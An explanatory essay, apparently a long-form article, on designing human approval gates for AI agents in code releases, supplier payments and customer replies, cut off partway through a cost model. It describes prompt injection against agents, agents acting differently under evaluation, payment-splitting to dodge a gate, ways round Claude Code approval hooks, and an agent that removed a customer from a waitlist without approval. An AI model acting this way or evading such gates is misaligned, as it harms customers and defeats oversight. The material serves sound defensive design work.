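# Human approval gates for code deployment, payments and customer messages

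## What an approval gate is and where one can sit

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running commands, making payments or sending messages. Companies now use coding agents to write changes to live software, and support agents to answer customers and cancel their orders. In October 2025 the finance company Ramp announced agents that assign invoices to accounts, approve them and process the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing*. A company that installs an agent has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval first.

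An approval gate is a point in a workflow where an action stops until a named person, the approver, allows or refuses it. Gates are older than AI agents. The Amazon Web Services guide *Add a manual approval action to a stage* describes how a software release can stop at a chosen point and resume only when someone with the right permissions approves it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let users set limits in advance, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 accept written rules. Limits and rules narrow what an agent may attempt, while a gate requires a person to decide on a particular action before it takes effect.

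### Controls that resemble a gate

An automatic check is a test, rule or classifier that allows or blocks an action without a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, recommends "guardrails" for automatic validation and human review for approval decisions, but it also says "a person or policy" may give the approval, so it does not clearly separate the two. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces that the code-hosting company's AI assistant, Copilot, can approve a code change, and that this approval can count towards the number a project requires before accepting the change. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. A project that requires one approval and switches the feature on could satisfy its own rule with no human reviewer. Copilot's approval is an automatic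 check under the definition used here, even though GitHub calls it an approval.

A notification tells a person about an action but does not stop it. In AWS, notifications are optional, and the release halts at the gate whether or not anyone receives one. In review afterwards, a person inspects all actions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. This can lead to a correction and to better rules, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm.

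Some gates can let actions through without approval. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that, by default, administrators can bypass a project's release rules and force a release through. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, warns that its gates can fail less visibly. They can depend on a rule that decides which actions need review, and the software applies that rule again when the agent resumes. If the result is different the second time, the software ignores the reviewer's decision and runs the action, even if the reviewer refused it.

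### A code change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page. A gate could sit at the start, on the agent's plan, or on each command the agent tries to run while writing the fix. Wang and colleagues point out that with gates on commands, a single request to restructure a login module can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its change to the project's shared code. Automated tests usually run at this stage. Running them is risky because the test process may have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub doesn't run them on Copilot's code until a person approves. In 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets projects remove this gate to get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

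Next, a reviewer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. If the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count approval from the developer who asked Copilot for the work, so a second person must approve it. This is a form of segregation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares an action may not also approve it.

After code is merged, it may go through another round of tests before it goes live, and a gate can sit just before release. GitHub lets a project name up to six people or teams as release reviewers. Any one of them can approve a release, and GitHub withholds the live system's passwords until one does. A project can also bar the person who started a release from approving it, but this rule is off by default.

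In a staged release, a company gives new code to a small share of users first, then widens the audience in steps. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers compare the new version's error rate with the old one's and how, if the gap is too wide, the system pauses the release and either restores the old version automatically or alerts a person. A company could add an approval gate before each widening of the audience. Once everyone has the new version, the remaining decision is whether to withdraw it, and a slow gate at that point would prolong the fault.

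### A supplier payment

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes the steps an emailed invoice can go through before any money moves. The agent, part of Microsoft's accounting software Business Central, imports the email. A supervisor then looks over the email and its attachment, which is the earliest gate in the process. Next, the agent reads the supplier's name and the amounts from the document and looks for the supplier in the company's records.

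If the supplier is new, the supervisor can tell the agent to create a payee record, which stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Microsoft says it blocks the record because companies usually confirm a new supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department. A gate could also block the record when an existing supplier's bank details change.

The agent then drafts the accounting entry, and a person decides whether the draft becomes an invoice in the books. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* classifies this step and the creation of suppliers as high-risk actions that always need human approval. Many companies also use what AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process* calls the three-way match. They compare the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, and schedule payment only if all three agree. Matching done by software is an automatic check,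 but the process includes an approval gate if a person must decide how to handle each mismatch.

Microsoft's agent only prepares drafts. Before the money can move, someone has to enter the payment and someone has to release it to the bank. A gate can sit between these two steps, as in maker-checker, a procedure in which one person enters the transaction and another verifies it before the bank carries it out. Settlement is the last step, and a gate can't stop a payment once it is final. On Fedwire, a Federal Reserve system for transfers between US banks, a payment becomes final and irrevocable when the Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank or sends it the payment order, whichever is earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System*.

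### A customer message

Suppose a customer asks the shop whether boots bought in a sale can be returned. The agent finds the returns policy on the shop's help pages, drafts a reply and sends it, and the customer buys the boots relying on the answer. Any benefit or harm from the message comes at that last step, when the customer acts on it.

A gate could sit on the source material that replies to customers draw on. AWS lists reviewing new or updated text for a company website among the uses of its release gate, and one such decision affects every later reply that draws on the page. A gate could also sit between drafting and sending, where a person reads each reply. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models, uses sending an email as an example of an action that needs consent every time, and a payment as an example of one that a rule can sometimes approve.

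An agent may also take actions for the customer, as well as write messages. The sample support agent in OpenAI's guide pauses before it cancels an order. A company could similarly send replies without approval and hold only cancellations and refunds. The company can still correct a message after sending it, but the customer may already have acted on it.

The position of a gate affects what the approver can know. Someone who approves a payee record or a help page in effect approves many later actions at once, but never sees the individual payment or reply. If the gate comes just before the action takes effect, the approver sees the action in its final form but has to review every one. OpenAI advises developers to put automatic checks next to the tool that takes the consequential action, because checks on an agent's input and output don't cover every step in between.

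### What the approver receives

What an approver can catch depends on what the request shows, so the request should begin with the exact action. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* advises showing what the action will do and all its details, which for a payment would include the recipient and the amount. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools for agents, 20 of which require approval. For its riskier tools, the system first produces a preview of what would change. At the gate it saves a copy of the complete request, and the agent can work on other tasks while it waits. After approval the system runs the saved copy, so the action cannot change between approval and execution. GitHub instead lets a code approval lapse if someone adds to the change after a reviewer has approved it.

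The request should also state how much the action affects and how much the approval covers. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an approver's yes or no can apply to future calls as well as the current one. After such an approval, later calls run without stopping for review.

A gate can also give the approver evidence. AWS lets a company attach comments and a link to the item under review. Microsoft's agent displays its reason for each entry that needs review. These reasons save time, but they come from the system whose work is being checked, so an approver who reads them without opening the invoice has verified little.

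An approver can have more choices than yes and no. LangChain's software lets the approver approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or reply directly when the agent has only asked a question. LangChain warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach and carry out the action more than once.

Finally, the company has to decide what happens if nobody answers. AWS treats seven days without a response as a failure. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* lists a 30-day limit for a release. In LangChain's software, an unanswered request stays pending. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours and turns to a manager after a day. For security testing, where an agent may probe live systems, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out. None of these lets an action go ahead without an answer, which seems right for a payment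 to an unknown account but less obviously right for the repair of a checkout page that is losing orders by the minute. Cloudflare also has the system record each decision, including who made it, when and why, and without that record nobody can later tell whether the gate helped.

### The risk profile of a workflow

Whether a gate is worth its delay depends on the kind of action behind it. Seven properties make up a workflow's risk profile.

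| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | How fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action |
| Detection time | The time between a wrong action taking effect and someone noticing |
| Spread | How many systems, accounts or people one wrong action reaches |
| Volume | How many actions of this kind occur in a given period, and so how many requests a gate would produce |
| Time pressure | How much harm or loss each hour of waiting causes |
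| Adversary | Whether someone is deliberately trying to get a wrong action through |
| Who bears the loss | Whether a mistake costs the company, its customer, its supplier or a bank |

The properties interact. An undo button is worth little if nobody notices the mistake until it can no longer be undone. Spread depends partly on design. In Google's worked example of a staged release, a fault that breaks 20% of requests but is released to only 5% of traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%. The presence of an adversary changes the problem more than any other property, because a forger can shape the evidence that the approver sees. A company that can pass the loss to someone else has less reason to pay for a gate.

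Working systems score only some of the factors relevant to an action's risk. Pan and Hou's system raises an action's risk by one level if it affects more than ten records, comes in a batch of more than five or can't be undone, and lowers it by one if it affects a single record. Actions rated "high" or above go to an approver. Over four weeks and 1,247 actions that changed data, the system raised the risk level needlessly 23 times. That count does not include wrong actions that scored too low to reach an approver, and the score leaves out detection time, time pressure, adversaries and who bears the loss.

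*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists three common arrangements in agent systems: approval before every potentially consequential action, a halt only when a risk signal appears (such as an irreversible operation or sensitive data), and review after the agent has acted. The main views on where a company should use gates are similar. One is that a person should approve every consequential action before it takes effect. Another is that a person should approve only actions above a risk threshold, set by amount, type of action or reversibility. The third is that automatic checks should decide what goes ahead, with people reviewing the results afterwards.

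## The case for approving every consequential action

On this view, a person must approve every payment, code release and message to someone outside the company, regardless of size. A $40 refund waits for approval just as a $40,000 transfer does. Cloudflare, whose platform developers use to build agents, tells them that "High-stakes operations (payments, deletions, external communications) need oversight". It advises asking for confirmation only when an action has meaningful consequences, so an agent can still search files or draft text without approval.

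Financial regulators take a similar view of software changes. The preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774*, which sets technical rules for financial firms, explains that small changes are not exempt because changes, "regardless of their scale, carry inherent risks". One wrong line of code can stop a bank's payments, just as a failed upgrade can. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, requires a supervisor to approve some messages to the public before a firm uses them. Amazon has reportedly required extra sign-off on some code changes.

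### Harm that nobody can undo

Review afterwards helps only if someone can still repair the damage, which is not possible with a final Fedwire transfer.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, highlighted a small case reported by ABC News. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens. But the customer who lost a place had no part in deciding to use an agent, and only stopping the agent before it acted would have protected them.

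Some actions also destroy the evidence that a later reviewer would need. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes a hypothetical example in which a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. They also want checkpoints before system resets and the deletion of critical records. The *Agentic AI addendum* from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency also lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions.

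### Misread and planted instructions

An agent can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require a restart. An attacker can also plant instructions in text that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a phishing email might contain a command for the agent that sorts the inbox.

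The agencies describe how this could go wrong in purchasing. A company gives one agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions through it. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because the actions come from a trusted agent, the logs look normal, and the company takes longer to notice.

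Tests before launch offer limited reassurance. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that the same prompt can lead to different actions. A hundred correct payments are therefore weaker evidence about the next one than they would be for ordinary software. An approver can stop a bad payment whether the agent misunderstood its task or an attacker misled it, as long as the request shows the actual recipient and amount.

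The agent should therefore not choose when to ask for approval. The agencies recommend that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need it. If the agent decided, an attacker who could persuade it to make a payment could also persuade it to skip the approval request.

### Segregation of duties

Accountants had to guard against untrustworthy insiders long before software agents existed. Their answer was segregation of duties, which divides the steps of a transaction among several people. Without it, one clerk might create payee records, enter invoices, release payments and check the bank statement against the books. That clerk could steal without anyone's help by inventing a supplier with a bank account the clerk controls, entering an invoice from it, paying the invoice and marking the payment as correct on the statement.

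If a colleague has to release payments, a clerk's false invoice reaches someone who can ask what the supplier delivered. If another colleague creates payee records, the clerk cannot add the false account alone. If someone else checks the bank statement, a theft that gets through is also harder to hide. With each duty reassigned, the thief has to deceive or recruit another person, and a person asked to join a theft may report it.

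The division also catches honest mistakes, although a clerk who mistyped an amount might spot the error alone by looking again the next morning. Catching theft requires a different person, because asking a clerk who is stealing to check their own work achieves nothing. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers companies that handle card data, says separating roles helps catch errors and also reduces fraud and theft "since two people would need to collude". It advises companies to arrange work so that no individual controls a process from end to end without an independent checkpoint.

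Small teams find this difficult, and the council lets them use other controls that keep people accountable. For example, a developer who is also an administrator could use separate accounts for the two roles. That reduces accidents, but the same person could still deliberately misuse both accounts without anyone else's help.

The purchasing agent described above controls the whole process alone. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommends that companies treat an AI system as a possible "malicious insider" when they analyse threats. One response is to divide the work among agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act. They would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Requiring a person makes sense because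 the same planted text could mislead two agents, especially if both run on the same model. The approver must also be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task, as GitHub requires for Copilot.

### The card-industry and EU rules on code

The PCI Security Standards Council requires companies to review custom software before releasing it. The review may be manual, automated or both. If people do the review, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and the change must be "Reviewed and approved by management prior to release". Someone with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a single change can involve three people.

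A company that automates its code review avoids those conditions, but someone with authority must still approve the change. A separate requirement covers every change to live systems and calls for "Documented change approval by authorized parties", along with testing and a plan for returning to a secure state.

The European Commission's rules supplement the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU law on how financial firms manage technology risks. They apply to all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Firms must ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and carry them out. The stated aims are to prevent conflicts of interest and keep the evaluation objective. A related access rule bars firms from giving anyone a combination of permissions that could be used to get around controls.

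The EU rules require a firm to have safeguards for emergency changes, but allow it to assess and approve those changes after making them. The article on changes also refers to "functions" that approve changes and doesn't specify that a person must do so. It strongly supports independent approval of every change, but offers weaker support for having a person read each one.

The 2026 guidance on agents comes closer to setting a risk threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should not carry out high-impact actions "without prior human approval", and they advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A routine reply to a customer might not need a gate under that scheme. However, they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the payments and releases that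 gates are meant to control.

### Someone has to answer for the action

The PCI Security Standards Council also defends human approval on grounds of accountability. It argues that AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility", so they should not hold roles that require someone to accept it formally, such as giving management-level approval. This argument would apply even to an agent that made fewer mistakes than any human approver. The council wants companies to log what an AI system does and hold one individual responsible for it, even if a large team runs the system. It also opposes fully automating the path from writing code to releasing it.

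Without a gate, a company may struggle to tell who or what made a decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a group of agents that approve payments together, with separate agents for planning, finding information and acting. In their example, when a payment goes wrong, the logs are fragmented and nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error. A gate can leave a clear record of who allowed the action and when.

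The approval record needs to name the person who approved the action. Cloudflare's sample approval screen submits each approval under the label "admin", so a company that copied the code would have to replace that label with the approver's identity. The European Commission tells financial firms to limit shared accounts for the same reason.

Responsibility does not always require a separate decision on each action, though. The PCI Security Standards Council gives the example of an AI system that installs software patches. A responsible person could approve the whole activity at once or each machine's patch separately, depending on the company's risk analysis. The council also accepts that an AI system may isolate part of a network during an attack without prior approval. In both cases, a named person can answer for the system without having seen the particular action. Responsibility is therefore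 a stronger reason to name an owner than to require approval for every action.

The main objection is that a named approver may take the blame without having real control. For example, a release manager might receive 200 requests a day, not understand the code in half of them, hear complaints whenever a release is late, and so approve almost everything. When a release causes an outage, the log shows the manager's name, and attention moves away from the people who built the agent and set the workload. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly supports the objection, warning that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and that their decisions can be hard to understand.

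Supporters of gates can reply that this manager lacked the means to do the job, and that their own guidance describes what was missing. The PCI Security Standards Council advises that people who approve changes should have the authority and knowledge to understand their effects. It calls code review tiring and most effective in small amounts, and recommends that companies monitor reviewers' workloads and assign them applications they know. The agencies add that people should be able to interrupt an agent during a task, and that company policies should define who is legally accountable.

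This is a good answer to the charge that gates are inherently unfair, but it creates a difficulty for the view it defends. The council's advice on workload is good practice, not a requirement, so a company could have documented approvals from an exhausted approver. And if people review well only in small amounts, every extra gate either requires more qualified reviewers or leaves less attention for each request. Measured catch rates can show how much protection approvers provide in practice. The arguments from irreversible harm and misled agents depend on those rates, while the argument from responsibility mostly does not.

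### From a written list to an enforced stop

A written rule does not stop an action by itself, because an agent or a hurried engineer may ignore it. Anthropic publishes a method for enforcing such rules with hooks in Claude Code, its coding agent. Hooks are scripts that run before the agent acts and can allow the action, ask a person for approval or block it.

Engineering leaders work with compliance and change-management staff to list the approvals that must remain, such as permission to release code or edit protected files. A platform engineer then writes a hook for each one. If the approver is the person using the agent, the hook prompts them and the agent waits for their response. If the approver is someone else, the hook blocks the action until it finds a record of that person's approval.

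Anthropic's example is an insurer's customer portal. The agent can release code to the development version without approval. The engineer has to confirm a release to the staging version, where the team tries out changes, unless it comes from the automated pipeline on the main branch. In that case, the approval to merge the code counts. A release to the live portal needs a change ticket that the release manager has approved for that exact version of the code. Without one, the hook blocks the release and displays instructions for getting one. The hook also blocks any release tool it has no rule for, and Claude Code stops the release if the script can't start or takes too long.

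An engineer can switch off a hook in a project's own settings. Anthropic therefore puts the essential hooks in managed settings, which an administrator controls and the engineer's settings cannot override. The script that a hook runs must also be in a folder that only an administrator can change, because otherwise the engineer could rewrite the script to allow everything.

Anthropic lists weaknesses even in this gate. An engineer can make the script allow a live release by altering the session's environment. The script recognises servers by name, so someone could get around it by giving the live server the development server's name. Settings sent from the online administration console are also easier to evade on a computer that the company doesn't manage. Anthropic recommends delivering the settings through device-management software and having the live server check the ticket as well. The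 server check is the stronger protection because it also covers a person who tries to release code without the agent.

The gate also relies on the agent being unable to edit the ticket records. The sample script checks the ticket's status and version but doesn't compare the approver with the person who requested the release, so the ticket system has to enforce segregation of duties.

Payments and customer messages need similar stops in the systems that carry them out. Cloudflare lets developers mark a tool as requiring approval, and its software then pauses the agent's code before that tool runs. Its sample code for sensitive actions can require several approvers and rejects a second approval from the same person. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at SuperAgentX AI propose a single policy engine outside all of a company's agents. The engine would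 consider who is acting, what they want to do, what the action would affect and the circumstances, then return a decision with any conditions, such as a person's approval.

To judge whether enforced gates are worth the delay, Anthropic suggests measuring how long actions wait at each gate and comparing how many violations reach live systems before and after the company adds the hooks.

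## The case for approving only above a risk threshold

An approver who reviews $40 refunds all morning has less attention left for a $40,000 transfer in the afternoon. People who favour a risk threshold see approval as a limited resource and want companies to use it where it prevents the most loss. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent without limits. AWS wants an agent to pause only where a person's judgment would change the outcome.

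Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly warns companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". FINRA, whose rules require approval of some brokers' messages, has proposed a more risk-based approach.

### Tiers in the AWS and Singapore guidance

AWS suggests a baseline with three levels. An agent may read data freely, but it needs one reviewer for a low-risk change to data. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which could mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. This is stricter than the word "threshold" implies, since even a $400 payment to a regular supplier or a one-line reply to a customer would need a person's approval. For those actions, the baseline matches the view that a person should approve everything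 consequential, although AWS lets each company adapt it.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* is less strict about some changes to the agents themselves, recommending only automated tests for small edits to an agent's instructions. A new tool integration also needs a colleague's review, and giving the agent more autonomy needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner. The tests run first, so reviewers don't see changes that fail them. If nobody answers an approval request, AWS recommends letting a low-risk change go ahead and sending a riskier one to a backup approver. AWS argues that heavy approval processes slow routine work and that people bypass them in emergencies.

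IMDA defines risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own work, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside content. Impact depends on what the agent can change and whether someone can reverse the change. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It counts payments and outgoing messages as irreversible, but describes agents that need approval only for payments above an amount the company chooses.

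Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked confirms it, while a reviewer audits a selection of cases later. Another 30%, such as fixes to failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval. Above a second threshold, a person must do the work instead of approving it. This applies to the remaining 10% of requests, which include releases to live systems and changes to permissions.

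The password resets show how an adversary can make a risk classification wrong. A mistaken reset is easy to reverse when the right employee requested it. If an impostor requested it, the company can reset the password again, but the impostor may already have read the mailbox. Asking the requester to confirm the reset gives no protection in that case, because the requester is the impostor.

AWS wants fixed rules to assign the tiers, because text planted in a request could cause a language model to rate the request as low-risk. The rules can take into account the type of action and circumstances such as the time of day or a sudden rise in requests. A model may suggest a rating if fixed rules then check it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose that such rules first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send everything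 else to a person, so that an action nobody anticipated reaches an approver. They warn that coarse categories stop too many safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

### Deriving the rule

Tiers only rank actions, but a company can compare costs to decide where the threshold for approval should be. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, and L the loss left after the company recovers what it can. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p × L.

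With a gate, the approver catches a share d of the wrong actions, which reduces the expected loss to p × (1 − d) × L. In return, the company pays c for the approver's time and w for the delay. It also loses something when the approver stops a correct action. A share 1 − p of actions is correct, the approver wrongly rejects a fraction f of those, and each false rejection costs the company B. The gate is cheaper than no gate when:

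p × L > c + w + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × B

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives the rule:

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is what the gate costs.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, uses a simpler version of the rule above that leaves out delay and false rejections. In its model, review is worthwhile if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the software read an item correctly and r is the probability of an error remaining after review. Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p × (1 − d) gives p × d × L > c. The paper concludes that one confidence threshold won't suit every item on a document. A misread account number can cost far more than a misread street name, so it justifies review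 at a much lower probability of error.

### Six invented cases

The table applies the rule to two actions from each workflow, using invented figures. Review and delay together cost $20 per action (c + w = $20), and approvers catch half of the wrong actions (d = 0.5) and never reject a correct one (f = 0). The last column shows the loss at which a gate breaks even, $20 ÷ (p × d).

| Action | p | L | Loss prevented (p × d × L) | Add a gate? | Break-even loss |
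|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code release | 0.016 | $1,000 | $8 | No | $2,500 |
| Destructive database change | 0.016 | $500,000 | $4,000 | Yes | $2,500 |
| Payment to a known supplier | 0.001 | $400 | $0.20 | No | $40,000 |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | 0.01 | $250,000 | $1,250 | Yes | $4,000 |
| Single customer reply | 0.03 | $100 | $1.50 | No | About $1,300 |
| Mass mailing | 0.01 | $200,000 | $1,000 | Yes | $4,000 |

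The single reply is the action most likely to be wrong, but it gets no gate because an error would cause only a small loss. The routine release and the database change are equally likely to be wrong and differ only in the size of the loss. If a wrong payment to a known supplier loses the full amount, the rule justifies a gate only for payments above $40,000.

Most of these answers would hold even if the guesses were far off. The database gate would pay for itself even if only one change in 12,500 were wrong, and the gate on bank details would do so at one in 6,250. A gate on a $400 payment to a known supplier would be justified only if more than 10% of such payments were wrong. The answer for routine releases is the closest to changing, because that gate would break even if 4% of releases went wrong instead of 1.6%.

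However, a company should not treat all replies alike. A wrong answer about returning a pair of boots costs far less than $1,300, but one about whether an insurance policy covers an operation could cost far more, and the customer might bear all of it. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low and leave out gates that its customers need.

### How recovery, delay and the catch rate change the answer

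Being able to undo an action lowers L. If the company has tested its backups and can recover from a bad database change for $2,000, a gate would prevent only $16 of expected loss per change, less than its $20 cost. The backups would cut the expected loss per change from $8,000 to $32, while a gate alone would cut it to $4,000. It therefore makes sense to look for a cheap way to undo an action before adding an approver.

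Delay can be the largest cost of an approval gate. If a broken checkout page loses $6,000 an hour, a 20-minute wait to approve the repair costs $2,000. Assuming the repair has the same error and catch rates as the releases in the table, the gate saves money only if a wrong repair would cost more than $250,000.

The assumption that approvers never reject a correct action also favours gates. Suppose an approver wrongly stopped 5% of correct mass mailings, and each one would have brought in $30,000. False rejections would cost an average of $1,485 per mailing, more than the $1,000 in losses the gate prevents.

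The catch rate matters just as much. When p is 0.01, the break-even loss is $4,000 if approvers catch half of the wrong actions. It rises to about $14,700 if they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that human reviewers caught in the experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Even at 13.6%, all three gates in the table would be worth their cost. But the gate on bank details would prevent only $340 of a $2,500 expected loss per change. A gate that passes the test is better than nothing, but another control may be better still. For example, if phoning the supplier on a known number cost $50 and caught 90% of false changes, it would prevent $2,250 of that loss.

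### Too few errors to measure

The rule needs values for p and L, and for rare events both are guesses. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows how much evidence is needed to establish a low error rate. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 100 payments without a mistake, the error rate could still be almost 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a mistake.

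A company that makes 250 payments a month to known suppliers would therefore need a year without a mistake to support the table's figure of 0.001. It would need longer if many of the invoices came from the same supplier, because invoices with the same layout can go wrong together. To justify removing the gate on database changes, the company would need to show an error rate below 0.008%, which takes about 37,000 changes without an error. Few companies make that many destructive changes, so a clean record will rarely be long enough. It is even weaker evidence if an attacker is waiting for the company to remove the gate.

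Losses are also hard to estimate, and the paper advises using money figures only where data support them. Otherwise it recommends ranked severity classes, which are roughly what AWS and Dayos use. The paper warns against judging a system by its average score, because thousands of correct street names could hide a few wrong account numbers. The software should have to meet a separate limit for each critical item. For the same reason, a payments agent with an excellent overall record might still need a gate on new bank accounts.

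### Split payments and batches

A limit on individual actions encourages people to split large ones. If payments above $5,000 need approval, someone can avoid the gate by sending $12,000 as three payments of $4,000. An agent might do the same without intending to deceive, because smaller payments let it finish its task sooner.

Huang and Zhou describe a broader problem of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". They recommend layers of limits, including caps on how often an agent can act and how much it can spend in total. In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the limits. EU payment rules likewise limit both individual small payments and series of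 them.

Approving many actions together can also make a gate affordable. Suppose a company pays 200 known suppliers $400 each. Using the table's figures, the expected loss is $0.40 per payment, or $80 for the batch. Approving each payment separately would cost $4,000. Approving the whole batch at once would cost $20 if the approver spent as long on it as on a single payment, and the gate would pay for itself if it prevented more than a quarter of the expected loss. The approver couldn't read 200 invoices in that time, but they could check for new account numbers and question a total that was twice last month's.

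### Standing permissions

An approver who keeps seeing the same request may want to approve it permanently. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant and accepts it for routine operations. It advises companies to tie each grant to a specific command, set of inputs or resource, and to make sure someone can review and revoke it. Riskier operations should either be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS opposes grants that cover every operation of one type regardless of its details, because they end human oversight of that whole type.

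Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, keeps some permissions longer than others, according to IMDA. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy may still request approval again if a familiar command looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, but a later version also writes an unexpected file.

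Users give agents wider permissions over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this increase may come from users changing a default they never wanted. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees both changes as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

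That explanation is plausible for code, where users can test the result and discard it. It is less reassuring for payments and messages, because an interruption may come too late. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions stopped serious mistakes.

A standing permission in effect fixes p at the value the approver estimated when granting it. The true value may change if the company switches models or an attacker takes over a supplier's email account. This is a good reason to give permissions an expiry date, even when nothing has gone wrong.

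### Gates that share an approver

The rule considers one gate at a time, but the same people usually review for several gates. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait, so time spent on one draft delays everything behind it. As the queue grows, a draft must be more likely to contain an error to be worth reviewing. The reviewer should then skip more drafts and spend less time on the others. The delay a gate causes and the share of errors it catches therefore depend on how many other gates there are.

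Suppose an approver reviews ten changes to bank details a day and catches half of the false ones. By the table's figures, this prevents $12,500 of expected loss a day. The company then adds gates to 90 small payments a day to known suppliers, and the approver's catch rate drops to 13.6% across all 100 approvals. The ten original gates now prevent only $3,400, while the 90 new ones together prevent about $5 and cost $1,800 to run. The size of the drop is an assumption, but even a much smaller drop would cost more than the new gates could save.

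A company should therefore choose its gates as a set. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds a limit on the share of cases that people review, or on the hours they spend reviewing. A company could rank possible gates by the loss they prevent per minute of review and add them in that order until it reaches the limit. It would then leave out some gates that pass the rule on their own. If those gates would prevent large losses, the company has a case for hiring another approver.

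Errors can also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting a be the share of actions without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β the rate at which errors spread. The average cost per action is:

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

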